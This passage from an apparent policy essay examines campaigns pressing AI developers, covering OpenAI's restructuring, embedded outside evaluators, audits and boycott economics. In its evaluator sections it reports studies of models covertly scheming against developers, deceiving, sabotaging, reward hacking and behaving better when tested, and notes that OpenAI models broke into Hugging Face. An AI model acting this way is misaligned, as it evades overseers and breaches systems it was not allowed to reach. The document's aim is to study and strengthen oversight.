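In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Weissman called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. When the settlement took effect, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter was also a director of the company. The nonprofit's right to dismiss the company's directors is a weak check if the same people sit on both boards, though they may still oversee themselves conscientiously.

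Shareholders can also remove the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. While the nonprofit holds 26 per cent of the shares and votes against removal, nearly all the other shareholders would have to agree:

66.7 / (100 − 26) ≈ 90 per cent.

If the nonprofit sold its shares, the figure would fall to 67 per cent.

The nonprofit will receive extra shares if the company's share value grows at least tenfold within 15 years, which is growth of about 17 per cent a year. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this gives the people who are supposed to halt a dangerous release an incentive to hurry. It also objects to the loss of the nonprofit's right to govern AGI. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology used to exclude AGI, so the nonprofit could in principle have decided not to sell it. The licence no longer excludes AGI.

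OpenAI also retained, on weaker terms, its charter's promise to stop competing with a careful rival that comes close to AGI first and to help that rival instead. Although the company has adopted the charter as its principles, the promise is not in its certificate of incorporation and so, in Not For Private Gain's view, is not legally binding.

Critics also dispute the price. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Aguilar and Bracy (2026), members of EyesOnOpenAI, write that no independent appraiser confirmed the nonprofit got fair value. Jennings hired an investment bank, Moelis, to analyse the deal, but the public has not seen a valuation. In the California memorandum, Bonta relied on OpenAI's assurance that the terms were fair.

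It will be hard to tell whether the safety committee uses its powers. The company must publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission, but the memorandum does not require the committee to publish its decisions. A September 2024 document that defines the committee's authority is not public.

### Is this change without regulation?

No new rule forced OpenAI to keep its nonprofit in charge, so this case meets the same definition as the others. It is still a poor example of what campaigners can do by themselves, because the attorneys general held the power to stop the deal.

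The power came from OpenAI's history as a charity, which no other frontier developer shares. Elon Musk's xAI, for example, was founded as a public benefit corporation and dropped that status in 2024. It had no nonprofit parent for an attorney general to protect, and the change attracted no attention until CNBC reported it more than a year later. Campaigners at other companies would need a different law, such as the consumer law that Kasky used against Nike.

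### Subpoenas to the critics

In August 2025, while the attorneys general were reviewing the plan, a sheriff's deputy came to the home of Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the small advocacy group Encode, with a subpoena from OpenAI. OpenAI sought his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Encode had joined the campaign against the restructuring and backed California's AI safety bill. After Calvin made the subpoena public in October, NBC News counted at least seven nonprofits that OpenAI had subpoenaed, including the San Francisco Foundation, the Future of Life Institute and The Midas Project, whose tracker had embarrassed several developers.

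OpenAI sent the subpoenas as part of its legal fight with Musk, who had sued to stop the restructuring. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side, and OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics and whether Musk, a competitor, was coordinating them. He called subpoenas a normal part of litigation.

The explanation is partly convincing, since Encode had filed the brief and Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. It is much less convincing for The Midas Project, which had publicly criticised Musk's company for missing its safety deadline. Investigating Musk's funding also doesn't require a lawyer's messages to legislators about a bill. Even Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

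Calvin said that Encode refused to hand over the private messages and that OpenAI did not pursue the matter. The Midas Project's founder described a more lasting problem, which was that insurers would no longer cover the group. A subpoena costs a company of OpenAI's size almost nothing, but a group with a few staff has to find a lawyer. In Baron and Diermeier's terms, OpenAI had raised the cost of campaigning against it, whatever its motive.

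### Musk's lawsuit and the events of 2026

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, argued that its leaders had betrayed the charity he had helped fund. In April 2026, weeks before the trial, OpenAI asked the two attorneys general to investigate Musk for improper and anti-competitive behaviour, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026).

On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony, an advisory jury in Oakland took about two hours to find that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The judge agreed and dismissed the case, as NPR's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had broken its obligations as a charity. Musk said he had lost on a "calendar technicality" and would appeal, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

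The trial still gave campaigners new material. On 6 May EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to reopen his agreement, citing messages between Altman and Microsoft executives that the coalition said raised doubts about the board's independence. Aguilar and Bracy wrote in July that Bonta's office had confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI. They also wanted the SEC to delay OpenAI's stock market listing until the company disclosed the risks of its structure. According to The Decoder, OpenAI is leaning towards waiting until 2027 anyway because of volatile markets.

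Other states have become involved without relying on charity law. On 12 June 2026 New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states (Harvey 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, a group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records and warned that it might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws (State attorneys general 2026). Those laws apply to every developer, so they could also help campaigners put pressure on companies that were never charities.

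OpenAI has kept at least one of its promises on time. Delaware had given it until late October 2026 to have two nonprofit directors who did not also sit on the company's board. In September it appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher who once led alignment research at OpenAI, to the nonprofit's board and its safety committee. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reports that he is joining both boards, but the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, says he will only be an observer on the company's board. Not For Private Gain had asked for a new, independent director with relevant expertise, and Christiano fits that description unusually well. Two other new directors, the financial executives David Vélez and Robin Vince, sit on both boards.

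## Certification and outside audits of frontier AI developers

Campaigners can't see whether OpenAI's safety committee uses its power to halt a release. But in the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting a few evaluators from other organisations work in their offices, with access to internal records and tools. If this access lets the evaluators judge a developer's safety, they could in principle issue a certificate for customers to look for, as wood buyers look for the FSC label.

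### Certificates for the company, tests for the model

AI developers can already be certified to one standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023. It describes how an organisation should manage AI. The organisation must write a policy, name the people responsible, assess the risks of its systems and correct the faults it finds. A certification firm checks that it does these things, then checks again each year until the certificate expires after three years. Amazon's cloud division announced its certification in November 2024, and Anthropic announced its own in January 2025.

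The standard sets no limit on what a model may be able to do. Suppose a developer's tests suggest that a new model could help a novice make a pathogen, and a manager with the authority to accept that risk does so and records the reasons. The certifier would check that the manager had followed the company's procedure, and the company could well keep its certificate. A hospital that buys the model learns from the certificate that somebody is in charge of AI risk, which is worth knowing, but not what the tests found about pathogens.

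Evaluators who test models before release examine the dangers directly. OpenAI has given outside groups early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, these groups tested whether the model could work alone for long periods, deceive people, plan laboratory work and carry out cyberattacks. *Scheming research*, by the British evaluator Apollo Research, lists a similar assessment of GPT-5.6 from July 2026, covering deception and sabotage. Apollo uses "scheming" to mean a model covertly working against its developers.

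Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught a break-in at Hugging Face that month, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks come from models that a developer uses internally before release. Risk also depends on the developer's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use. A model that can tell it is being tested may also behave better than usual.

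Anthropic also lets outsiders review some of the risk reports in which it argues that its models are safe enough. In a 2025 pilot, METR read redacted and unredacted drafts and asked for further evidence, and both sides revised their documents several times. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR 2026). METR agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too coarse, and it had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement mostly on evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests.

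METR could publish that criticism, which is more than the factory auditors of the 1990s could do. But according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, and METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to withhold it.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to "employee-like access" for a team of outside evaluators. They would verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess its models and how it trains them. He compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the company, and quotes METR's disclosure that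 some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies.

Sam Altman made the same promise within days. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), also links to calls for embedded evaluators by Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella. The White House accord of 29 September, signed by six companies, is less demanding because an auditor could meet its terms without working inside the company. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives all their reports.

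Anthropic and OpenAI have started. The table shows five of their arrangements.

| Evaluator | Developer | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research | Six staff in Anthropic's offices |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Access to saved versions of the model and monitoring records |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Six staff for four months |
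| Transluce | OpenAI | How good OpenAI's own tests for deception and manipulation are | Six weeks from early December |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially. The forum's letter goes further and rules out evaluators with other significant business with the developer. Accenture probably fails that condition because it has partnered with Anthropic since December 2025 to sell Claude-based services to its clients. Goodfire is also a doubtful case. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work and cites a report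 that OpenAI had considered buying the company.

Nonprofits had long asked for this kind of access, but the security incidents of that summer were probably the main reason they got it. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a September poll in which 73 per cent of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. An election was five weeks away, and several states were considering new rules. The forum published its letter, with more than 100 signatories, after the chief executives had made their promises, so it can only have influenced the terms, and it may have done so to some extent. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, and Transluce will describe its working conditions using a standard that the forum wrote.

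### One audit, step by step

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published the terms of its work at OpenAI in unusual detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

Transluce will judge whether the tests OpenAI runs on its models after training detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend). It will not judge whether the models are safe to release.

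OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. The team works on site with a handful of models, at least one of them unreleased, and can read the models' raw reasoning. To see more, the team has to ask OpenAI, which decides whether to allow it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It says the arrangement is not comparable to employee-level access.

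The team will read selected tests, many transcripts from earlier runs and the documents in which OpenAI argues that a model is safe. It can also run some of its own tests, so it doesn't have to rely entirely on what OpenAI has chosen to measure.

OpenAI pays for computing, equipment and desks, but Transluce takes no fee, which removes one of the main faults of factory audits. OpenAI still has some influence, because the two organizations plan a broader assessment in early 2027 and have not settled the details.

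Transluce writes the report, and OpenAI sees it before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. If the redactions affect Transluce's conclusions, it can say so. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the nonprofit's safety committee, which also receives the full report. The agreement forbids Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

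The last restriction matters because the break-in at Hugging Face involved an unreleased model. The public will therefore learn nothing from this audit about the kind of model that prompted the demand for an audit.

The other assessors work under similar limits. Apollo Research stresses in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's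 internal Slack messages. Employees "help you find your blind spots", she said. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to talk to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

METR has already published a report from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable concern, since details of how Anthropic accelerates its research might make a race more dangerous. But the redactions leave readers to take METR's judgment largely on trust, as Nike's customers once had to trust Nike's auditors. Still, NPR credits the report with new concern about how close developers are to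 AI that improves itself.

### Graded audits and licensed verifiers

After 2026, a developer with an ISO certificate, one that gives Transluce access for six weeks and one that has METR on site all year could each say that outsiders had assessed it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to distinguish such cases. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they continuously verify the company's claims, using methods that would work even if the company tried to deceive them. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, runs AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes audits of frontier developers.

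A level describes how far one can trust the audit, so a reckless company could in principle undergo a very thorough audit. Levels would still help buyers, who could discount a good result from a shallow audit. Some of the co-authors work for organisations that could carry out or sell audits, including METR, Apollo, Transluce and the product-testing company UL Solutions. They stand to gain from more auditing, but they also know more than almost anyone else about how to do it.

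Another proposal would have a state license private verifiers. Fathom, an American nonprofit, has promoted the idea and calls the verifiers independent verification organisations. The state would set broad goals, and the verifiers would write detailed standards and inspect developers that volunteered. Developers that passed would get some protection in court. SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would have let certified developers use their certificate as a defence in lawsuits over harm, but it did not pass that year.

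Legal protection would give developers a reason to seek a certificate even if no customer asked for one. It would also make lenient verifiers more attractive to them, because an undemanding certificate would protect a company in court just as well as a strict one. The FSC has the same weakness, and a state could limit it only if it were willing to revoke licences. A licensing scheme would require a new law, so campaigners could not set it up by themselves.

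### Nuclear power and chemicals

Developers might instead inspect one another. American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, within months of the accident at Three Mile Island, because they feared that another accident at any plant would close them all. INPO sends teams that include engineers from other companies to watch the operators at each plant. It gives the plant a confidential rating and discusses the results with the industry's chief executives, so a badly run company is embarrassed in front of its peers. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

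INPO had the backing of a regulator that could close plants. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes how INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its owner to change much. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took a harsh assessment to the company's board, and senior executives left. INPO knew about the problem first, but the company did not listen until the regulator acted.

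American nuclear plants became much more reliable over the following two decades. Because every nuclear utility joined INPO and the regulator was also tightening its own rules, nobody can say how much of the improvement INPO caused. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, study nuclear power and aviation and conclude that industry bodies can do useful safety work in AI as well, but they also address recommendations to national regulators. The utilities risked little by sharing information, since most sold power in their own territories and could not take one another's customers. An Anthropic engineer who inspected OpenAI, by contrast, would learn things that OpenAI wants to keep from Anthropic.

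Responsible Care, the programme that American chemical makers set up after Bhopal, gives a better test because many companies stayed out. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution and emergency planning. At first the trade association did not send in outside auditors or expel companies that fell short. In a 2000 study, Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members did not improve their toxic emissions faster than other chemical companies, and found some evidence that they improved more slowly. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later found that members' plants polluted more than comparable plants outside the programme.

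King and Lenox argue that a programme without penalties attracts companies that want a good reputation without doing the work. The White House accord also has no penalties, but unlike Responsible Care, it calls for outside auditors from the start.

### Who would ask for a certificate?

Software companies routinely pay for outside security audits because corporate buyers won't sign contracts without them, and Microsoft has begun to ask some of its AI suppliers for ISO 42001 certification. These buyers want to know whether a supplier will leak their data or its model will give their staff wrong answers. A bank has much less reason to ask whether a stranger could use the same model to make a weapon, because the bank would bear almost none of the harm. Customers are therefore likely to demand audits of reliability and security long before they demand audits of catastrophic risk.

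Insurers have produced a safety label before. In the 1890s, when electric wiring was burning down buildings they covered, American fire insurers paid for the laboratory that became UL Solutions. The AI Underwriting Company, which started selling cover in 2025, takes a similar approach. It has written a standard for AI agents, has outsiders check companies against it and insures those that pass. But in November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG and two other American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies.

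A policy limit shows why insurers would pay for only some kinds of safety. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an insurer covers a developer for up to $500 million and that each year there is a 2 per cent chance of a claim that large. If an audit halves that chance, the insurer's expected cost falls from $10 million to $5 million, so it can offer a discount of up to $5 million to developers that have the audit. Now add a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that costs society $500 billion. The expected loss to society is $50 million a year, but the insurer's share is only

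$500 million / 10,000 = $50,000.

An audit that prevented the disaster would be worth a thousand times as much to society as to the insurer. The nuclear insurer had a stronger motive to prevent a disaster, because a meltdown destroys an expensive plant it has insured.

Governments can create demand for audits by requiring them of suppliers. To sell to American federal agencies, cloud companies must pass a security review called FedRAMP, and they hire outside assessors for it. A similar rule for frontier models would reach every developer with federal contracts. But the largest military buyer spent 2026 pressing developers to remove limits on their models, and the accord does not make audits a condition of federal business.

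Investors have demanded audits without a law. Most companies on the New York Stock Exchange already had their accounts audited before Congress required it in 1934, because people would not lend or invest based on unaudited figures. Now that Anthropic is listed, a safety failure could cost its shareholders a lot of money, so some of them may want METR's findings for the same reason. There is little sign of this demand yet, and shareholder proposals at the AI companies have barely addressed safety testing.

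### What no test can certify

Even with plenty of demand, a certifier would need a test that separates safe models from dangerous ones, and nobody has one for the gravest risks. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Developers publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on them. Cotra fears that the science does not yet support the talk of "verifying" and "auditing".

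Part of the difficulty is statistical. If testers run n independent trials and see no failure, the highest failure rate p that is still reasonably consistent with their results, at 95 per cent confidence, satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n.

If a model completes 10,000 trials without a failure, its failure rate could still be about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a model used a billion times a day would fail about 300,000 times a day. Testers can run more trials, but the calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use, and that assumption fails if the model recognises that it is being tested.

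Tests for dangerous abilities have a different problem. If a model fails to design a pathogen, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the right way to ask. A later user with better tools might succeed with the same model. In October, Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said of Anthropic's programme that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

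Auditors can do better with narrower claims. They can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model and whether the board saw the results. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building audits around specific safety claims that evaluators try to disprove. Apollo will test four such claims at OpenAI, including the claim that no model has tried to subvert its developers during internal use. Apollo can search OpenAI's records for such an attempt, but it would not find one that a model had kept out of the records.

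## What the cases share, and where AI differs

Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators into their offices, though no law required it. The table compares that concession with 15 other demands from the same cases. "Cost" is a rough judgment of what the company gave up by agreeing, relative to its size at the time. "Law in view" means officials were enforcing or preparing rules on the same subject.

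| Target | Demand | Cost | Could outsiders check? | Did rivals follow? | Law in view? | Promise | Practice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home Depot, 1999 | Stop selling old-growth wood | Low | Partly | Yes | No | Yes, but narrower | Partly kept | Unknown |
| Nike, 1998 | Better conditions at suppliers | Medium | Hardly, before 2005 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Cleaner air, few better audit grades | Higher pay in Indonesia, partly through the law |
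| Clothing brands, 2013 | Binding factory inspections | Medium | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes, by contract | Most repairs done | Safer buildings |
| Soy traders, 2006 | Stop buying soy from newly cleared land | Low until 2026 | Yes | Yes, jointly | Yes | Yes, mostly dropped in 2026 | Largely kept until then | Less deforestation |
| Food companies, 2015–16 | Cage-free eggs | Low at first | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes, some dropped | Mixed | More cage-free hens, partly through the law |
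| ExxonMobil, 2021 | New directors, a climate plan | Medium | Yes | No | No | Three seats, a net-zero goal | Output rose | No clear change |
| Alphabet and Meta, 2024–26 | Reports on AI risks | Low | Yes | Not applicable | Partly | No | No | None |
| IBM, Microsoft and Face++, 2018 | Fix unequal error rates | Low | Yes | Once named | No | Yes | Errors fell sharply | More accurate software |
| Amazon, Microsoft and IBM, 2020 | Stop selling facial recognition to police | Low | No | Not the main police suppliers | Yes | Yes, with exceptions | Apparently kept | Police used other suppliers |
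| Frontier developers, 2023–25 | Publish safety frameworks | Low | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Mostly published | Unknown |
| Frontier developers, 2023–25 | Pause if safeguards fall short | High | Partly | Yes, then all weakened it | Yes | Yes, since weakened | No known pause under it | Unknown |
| Google, 2018 | Leave Project Maven | Low | Partly | No | No | Yes, weapons pledge dropped in 2025 | Contract not renewed | Project went on |
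| OpenAI, 2026 | Limit the Pentagon's use of its models | Medium | No | No | Government opposed limits | Tighter wording | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI, 2024 | End restrictive exit agreements | Low | Yes | Anthropic did | No | Yes | Kept | Former staff freer to speak |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Keep the nonprofit in control | High | Partly | Not applicable | Yes | Yes, in part | Nonprofit kept its safety powers | Unknown |
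| Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026 | Admit outside evaluators | Medium | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Begun | Too early to tell |

Companies agreed to eight of the nine low-cost demands. The exception is the request for reports at Alphabet and Meta, where the founders hold most of the votes and did not need other shareholders' support. In the five rows where no law was in prospect, the cost was low or medium. So companies do sometimes change without the prospect of a law, but mostly when the change costs them little.

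The promises on soy and eggs cost companies little at first but became expensive later, and some or all of the companies then went back on them. The AI developers' promise to pause was always going to be expensive to keep, and they weakened it too. It helped if outsiders could check a promise, but the soy traders still left a pact that anyone could monitor by satellite. When campaigners asked a company to stop supplying a customer, another supplier usually took its place.

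Only six rows include an identifiable better outcome, and none of the six concerns a catastrophic risk from AI. The table also makes campaigns look more successful than they are, because it leaves out, for instance, the hunger strikes outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind and the many campaigns that nobody wrote about because they failed.

### How often campaigns win

Studies of large samples help with that problem. King (2008) collected American boycotts that national newspapers had reported between 1990 and 2005, whether or not they worked. NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think* reports that 53 of the 144 companies, or 37 per cent, conceded. Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change* describes another study, in which companies gave in to about 22 per cent of 210 boycotts. Even these rates are probably too high for campaigns in general, because researchers'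 lists leave out the smallest boycotts.

Boycotts that got a lot of media coverage succeeded more often, and companies whose reputation had recently suffered were more willing to concede. Summaries of the study disagree about whether an earlier fall in sales also mattered. King thinks managers fear for their company's reputation more than its revenue, so a boycott can succeed without reducing sales. Reporters may also give more space to boycotts that are already winning.

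*The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011), a later study of much the same set of boycotts, examined what makes a boycott damaging. The choice of target mattered more to the share price than anything the campaigners did. Demonstrations and celebrity endorsements brought more coverage but did not affect the share price. Large companies were more exposed to both media coverage and share price losses, while the share prices of companies with money to spare held up better. Frontier developers are famous and, for now, very well funded, so campaigners should find it easier to embarrass them than to hurt them financially.

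Activists seem to look for companies that can't afford a long fight. Lenox and Eesley (2009), in *Private Environmental Activism and the Selection and Response of Firm Targets*, studied environmental campaigns against American companies from 1988 to 2003. According to Sinha (2019), in *The Impact of NGO Campaigning on Firms' Stock Performance*, they found that activists went hardest after larger, more polluting companies with smaller capital reserves. *What drives firm response to stakeholders?* (Boston College Center for Corporate Citizenship, 2014) reports that companies have given more in response to wealthier groups and to causes that the public regards as legitimate.

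Companies may also respond to a campaign without doing what it asks. *Keeping Up Appearances* reports that boycotted companies take up more socially responsible activities, which can repair their image without changing the disputed practice. *Organizational Responses to Public and Private Politics* (2019) found that American oil companies between 1982 and 2010 adopted new practices when climate activists testified about the industry in congressional hearings, but mostly changed how they presented themselves when activists protested at the companies. Companies under heavy pressure of one kind also responded less to the other.

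The oil study covers one industry, and Congress may have held hearings on the companies that were easiest to change. Still, its findings fit the record of the safety frameworks, where developers readily published documents but changed their practices much less.

### Do voluntary promises make laws less likely?

If a campaign wins a modest promise, people may stop asking for a law. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this in experiments with voters, activists and government officials. They told some participants about a voluntary environmental programme and then asked everyone about stricter government rules. Fairly modest programmes reduced the demand for strict rules in all three groups, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

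The result is uncomfortable for AI safety groups because the commitments they most want are industry-wide. A legislator who hears that the leading developers have already agreed to audits in the White House accord may well move on to another issue.

Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, tried to reproduce the effect with over 2,800 Americans and mostly could not. Industry-wide action had no significant effect across all participants, and it lowered support for regulation by less than two points out of 100 among those who had taken in the information. In a new test with Walmart's real efforts to protect bees from insecticides, support rose by about three points. Participants who read about Walmart thought the company was less likely to oppose a law, which raised their support for one, but they also thought someone was already fixing the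 problem, which lowered it. The two effects nearly cancelled out.

Kim and colleagues tested only the general public, however, so their result is not evidence about the activists and officials in the earlier experiments. The few dozen legislators and staff who decide whether an AI bill moves forward affect its fate more than a three-point shift in public opinion does.

The safety frameworks support the more hopeful view, since legislators used them as a model. But California's law also copied their main weakness by letting each developer decide what to promise. In theory, too, campaigners need not choose between pressuring companies and pressuring governments. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, Egorov and Harstad model a contest in which activists boycott a company partly to make regulation more likely, and the company restrains itself to prevent regulation.

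### Copying the egg campaigns

In 2023 Jamie Harris, who has researched the history of social movements, argued that AI safety groups should learn from the campaigns for cage-free eggs. Animal advocates had won about 3,000 corporate policies in a decade, and most companies whose deadlines had passed had kept their promises. Harris thought AI already had research institutes that advise developers and small volunteer groups that protest against them, but lacked a group like The Humane League, with paid staff to keep up the pressure on companies. Harris suggested that AI safety groups, which had money but few campaigners, could pay animal groups to lend them experienced staff.

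A campaigner who had just left The Humane League to work on AI was sympathetic but raised two problems. The first was that companies, in the campaigner's view, simply compare costs, much as in Baron and Diermeier's rule. Switching to cage-free eggs makes one ingredient slightly more expensive, by an amount a company can calculate. A developer that falls behind in AI might lose almost unlimited money, so no campaign could threaten a large enough loss. The second problem was that nobody had worked out exactly what to demand, and campaigners could not ask a developer to accept audits before anyone had decided what counted as an audit.

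Vague demands are less of a problem now that evaluators have published conditions for their access and The Midas Project has shown that a small group can track promises with deadlines. Cost is a harder problem.

Take a hypothetical developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, and suppose campaigners ask it to hold back its next model for three months. It goes on selling its existing models, so it loses only the customers who leave for something newer. Suppose that the loss grows steadily during the delay until it reaches a share s of revenue, then shrinks steadily until all the customers are back, D years after the delay began. On average the developer is missing half of that peak share. If a fraction m of the lost revenue would have been profit, then

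lost profit = m × $50 billion × s × D / 2.

The table assumes m is one half. It uses a mild case and a severe one because nobody outside the companies knows s or D. The last column shows how many people would have to cancel a $20 monthly subscription for a year to do the same damage.

| Case | Peak loss of revenue (s) | Time until customers return (D) | Lost profit | Equivalent cancellations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
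| Mild | 5 per cent | 1 year | $0.6 billion | 5.2 million |
| Severe | 20 per cent | 3 years | $7.5 billion | 62.5 million |

The largest claim for paid cancellations during the ChatGPT boycott was 1.5 million. That figure is doubtful, and even if it is right, it is less than a third of what the mild case requires. Older boycotts did far less damage in dollars. In slides on past campaigns, Soule (2021), a Stanford researcher who studies protest, lists $50 million in lost sales at the clothing company Fruit of the Loom during a 2009 boycott over a factory closure in Honduras.

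Share prices suggest a larger threat. The Kellogg School of Management reports that the shares of boycotted companies in King's research fell by half a per cent on average when campaigners announced the boycott. For a developer worth $1 trillion, that is $5 billion, which is more than the delay costs in the mild case and less than in the severe one. But the boycotts King studied were prominent enough to appear in national newspapers. Sinha looked at 7,729 campaign events against 405 American companies, whether prominent or not, and found an average fall of only 0.1 per cent. The fall was 0.26 per cent for environmental campaigns, and there was no significant effect for other campaigns, which would include one about AI.

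The calculation leaves out two things that could change the answer. A developer may believe that the first to reach some level of AI will win a prize much larger than today's revenue, in which case losing three months could look ruinous. But customers and investors may reward a developer for taking care, as investors seemed to do when Anthropic paused its releases in November 2026. In that case s could be negative, and the developer wouldn't need a campaign to persuade it.

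Harris answered that if falling behind is so damaging, then a campaign that slows a developer slightly, by distracting its managers or driving away recruits, also does serious damage. The former Humane League campaigner found this persuasive. It is only partly right, though, because competition increases the harm of conceding as well as the harm a campaign can do. If each week of delay does the developer about the same damage, a campaign has to set it back 13 weeks before a 13-week pause becomes the better choice. To win a report that takes staff one week to write, the campaign only has to threaten more than one week of delay. Competition therefore makes AI developers more vulnerable to small demands, but it doesn't make a pause achievable.

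### Rivals abroad and joint restraint

In the calculation, the developer loses money because its customers can switch to other developers. If every developer waited for the same three months, s would be close to zero. But campaigners in San Francisco and London have almost no influence on developers in China, and nobody can recall an open model after its release.

This difference is real but easy to exaggerate. An American bank or hospital is unlikely to move to a Chinese service because of a three-month wait. A developer six months ahead of the best open model would still be ahead after a three-month delay. Critics of the Bangladesh Accord also warned that its rules would drive buyers to other countries, but the country's garment exports kept growing. Competition from abroad makes it doubtful that one company will pause for long, but most of the demands in the table, such as publishing test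 results, do not slow a developer at all, so competition does little to justify refusing them.

Developers could remove much of the problem by agreeing to pause together, but that might break competition law, as Brazilian officials accused the soy traders of doing. American law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to rivals who jointly limit what they sell. Customers who win such a case can recover three times their losses.

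A good motive is not a defence under antitrust law. In the 1970s a society of American engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978, because the law assumes that competition is good for the public and doesn't let private groups decide otherwise. Officials have reason to be suspicious of agreements that claim to serve the public. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, which they had presented as cooperation on a public problem. The case ended in a settlement that prohibited the arrangement.

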